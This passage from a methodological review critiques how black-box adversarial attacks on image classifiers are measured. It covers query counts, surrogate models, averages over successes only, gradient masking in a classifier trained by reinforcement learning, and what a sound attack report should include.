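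The feedback an attacker gets also matters. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, distinguished attackers who have few queries, partial information or only the label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by the feedback they get and by the data and models the attacker starts with. They found that some newer attacks had beaten older ones only because they were given more knowledge. When they gave one of the older attacks access to surrogate models too, the newer paper's claim to beat it no longer held.

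Published attacks that get more feedback from the model aren't always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted attacks that use all the scores to a setting where the model returns only the top few. The adapted attack was the best yet for that setting, but still worse than existing attacks that use only the label, which is strictly less information. The attacks for the top-few setting must therefore be far from the best possible, and a model that resists them may still be easy to fool.

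Surrogate models can replace queries almost entirely. The joint face attack needed a mean of 11 queries to fool FaceNet, but the attacker computed 150 gradients on each of three surrogates for every patch submitted. That is about 11 × 150 × 3 = 4,950 gradient computations on the attacker's own machines. It is reasonable to leave these out of the query count, because they use none of the victim's resources and raise no suspicion. But the mean of 11 then assumes that the attacker already has three good face recognisers.

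### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers average queries over successful attacks only, which can make the weaker attack appear to need fewer queries. Suppose two attacks each get 100 images, half easy and half hard, and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images fooled | 50, at 200 queries each | 50, at 150 queries each |
| Hard images fooled | 0 | 45, at 3,000 queries each |
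| Success rate | 50% | 95% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 200 | 1,500 |
| Mean queries, all images | 5,100 | 1,925 |
| Total queries per success | 10,200 | 2,026 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than Attack A on every easy image and also fools most of the hard ones. Its average query count is still 7.5 times as high, because the usual average includes only successful attacks, and only B succeeds on any hard images. If each failure is counted at the full query limit, B has the lower average.

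Average distances can also mislead when an attack's success rate differs between models. RL Min Norm's images had a mean L2 distance of 0.12 on the vision transformer and 0.29 on VGG-16, both with CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded on only 17% of the transformer's images, compared with 55% of VGG-16's. If the averages cover successes only, as seems likely, the transformer's lower figure probably comes from a few images that were close to being misclassified anyway, so it is weak evidence that the transformer is easier to fool.

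A success curve shows, for each number of queries (or each distance), the share of all images that the attack has fooled by that point. Failed attacks stay in the denominator, and readers can compare two attacks at whatever limit they care about. A median distance without a success rate is not a substitute. Mahmood and Rathbun criticise the evaluations of two label-only attacks for reporting only that, because readers can't tell how many of the images fooled the model.

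### What a gradient-free attack adds

An upper bound can also be loose because one kind of attack happens to work poorly on the model. If a network's gradients are tiny or erratic, a gradient attack may miss a nearby failure. This problem, called gradient masking, has led to false claims of security.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), for example, Zou, Singelée and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the classifier, not the attacker. For each training image, the classifier picks a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Half of the time it picks at random, to keep exploring. The table gives a six-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

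| Training | PGD | Images made on an ordinary network | APGD-CE | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 11.96% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.0% | 9.5% | 24.9% | 19.55% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 48.6% | 30.9% | 36.3% | 32.41% |

The attacks had different limits, so only comparisons under the same attack are reliable. Under PGD, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 5.0% to 55.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. The gain was 1.3 points under APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack that adapts as it runs, and 0.36 points under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The 0.36-point gain amounts to about 36 images if the group used the whole test set, and could easily be chance.

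Zou and colleagues explain the difference by following PGD step by step. On the ordinary network, each step pointed in a similar direction to the one before, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means exactly the same direction). On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. The gradient was also only about a sixth as large. The reinforcement-learning network was still vulnerable to images made by attacking an ordinary network, which cut its accuracy to 8.3% without using its gradients.

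The 55.8% accuracy under PGD suggests a problem with the attack, because the limit on its changes was so large. An L2 distance of 7 is enough to shift every colour value in a 32×32 image by about 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A working attack with a limit that large should fool almost any undefended classifier.

The 11.6% and 11.96% in the Square Attack column may be the accuracies left after four attacks combined, not after Square Attack alone. The figures come from AutoAttack, a package that normally runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that have survived so far. The group's figures fall or stay the same from each attack to the next, as they would in such a sequence. If so, the table doesn't show what Square Attack achieves alone. It shows that Square Attack fooled another 2% to 3% of images after three gradient attacks had finished, which is a good reason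 to include it. The conclusion about ordinary and reinforcement-learning training would still stand.

With adversarial training added, reinforcement learning did better in every column, including the one for Square Attack, so that gain seems real. But longer training may explain part of it, because the networks trained by reinforcement learning made 2,000 passes through the data, while the ordinary ones apparently made 100.

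A defence that rounds the model's scores, or returns only the label, can stop score-based attacks without making the model any more robust. Anyone testing such a defence should also use a label-only attack, such as DevoPatch or RLGPA.

### What a sound report would contain

A report on a black-box attack should first state its threat model in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For PatchAttack, this might be "up to four 45×45 squares anywhere in the image, with all 1,000 scores returned, 10,000 queries, no surrogate model, and labelled photographs of every class". The report should also state whether images that the model misclassified before the attack count as successes.

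The query count should cover every image the victim model processes for the attacker, including images used to train the agent, tune its settings and clean up the result, as well as those used in failed attacks. RLAB's published count probably leaves out the queries from its sensitivity analysis, so it could be too low by a factor of thousands. Surrogate models and the computation used on them should be reported separately. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that rely on surrogates by running time, because attackers care about what they can achieve in an hour, not the number of iterations.

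Any claim that reinforcement learning improves an attack also needs a random-search baseline with the same choices, starting knowledge and stopping rule as the agent. The baseline should get as much tuning as the agent. The Sparse-RS comparison couldn't isolate the effect of learning because the two attacks used different patterns.

Testers need to run an attack with several random seeds because the agent's result depends on its early draws. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image 60% of the time. If the tester runs it five times independently and keeps the best run, the success rate rises to 99%, since all five runs fail only 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% of the time. Keeping the best run helps tighten an upper bound on robustness, but it takes up to five times the queries. A comparison of two attacks should report the mean and spread over runs. The number of images also limits precision. With 100 images and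 a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence that one attack is better.

If the model has a defence, the tester should adapt the attack to it. For the traffic-sign classifier, the tester could search for the best patch position instead of using a random one, and reward the agent for every masked copy of the sign that the network gets wrong. That reward would let the agent learn from partial progress long before the final label changed. The tester can read the predictions for the masked copies even if an outside attacker can't. Each test of a new patch would take at least 36 runs of the network, and up to 666 if those predictions disagree.
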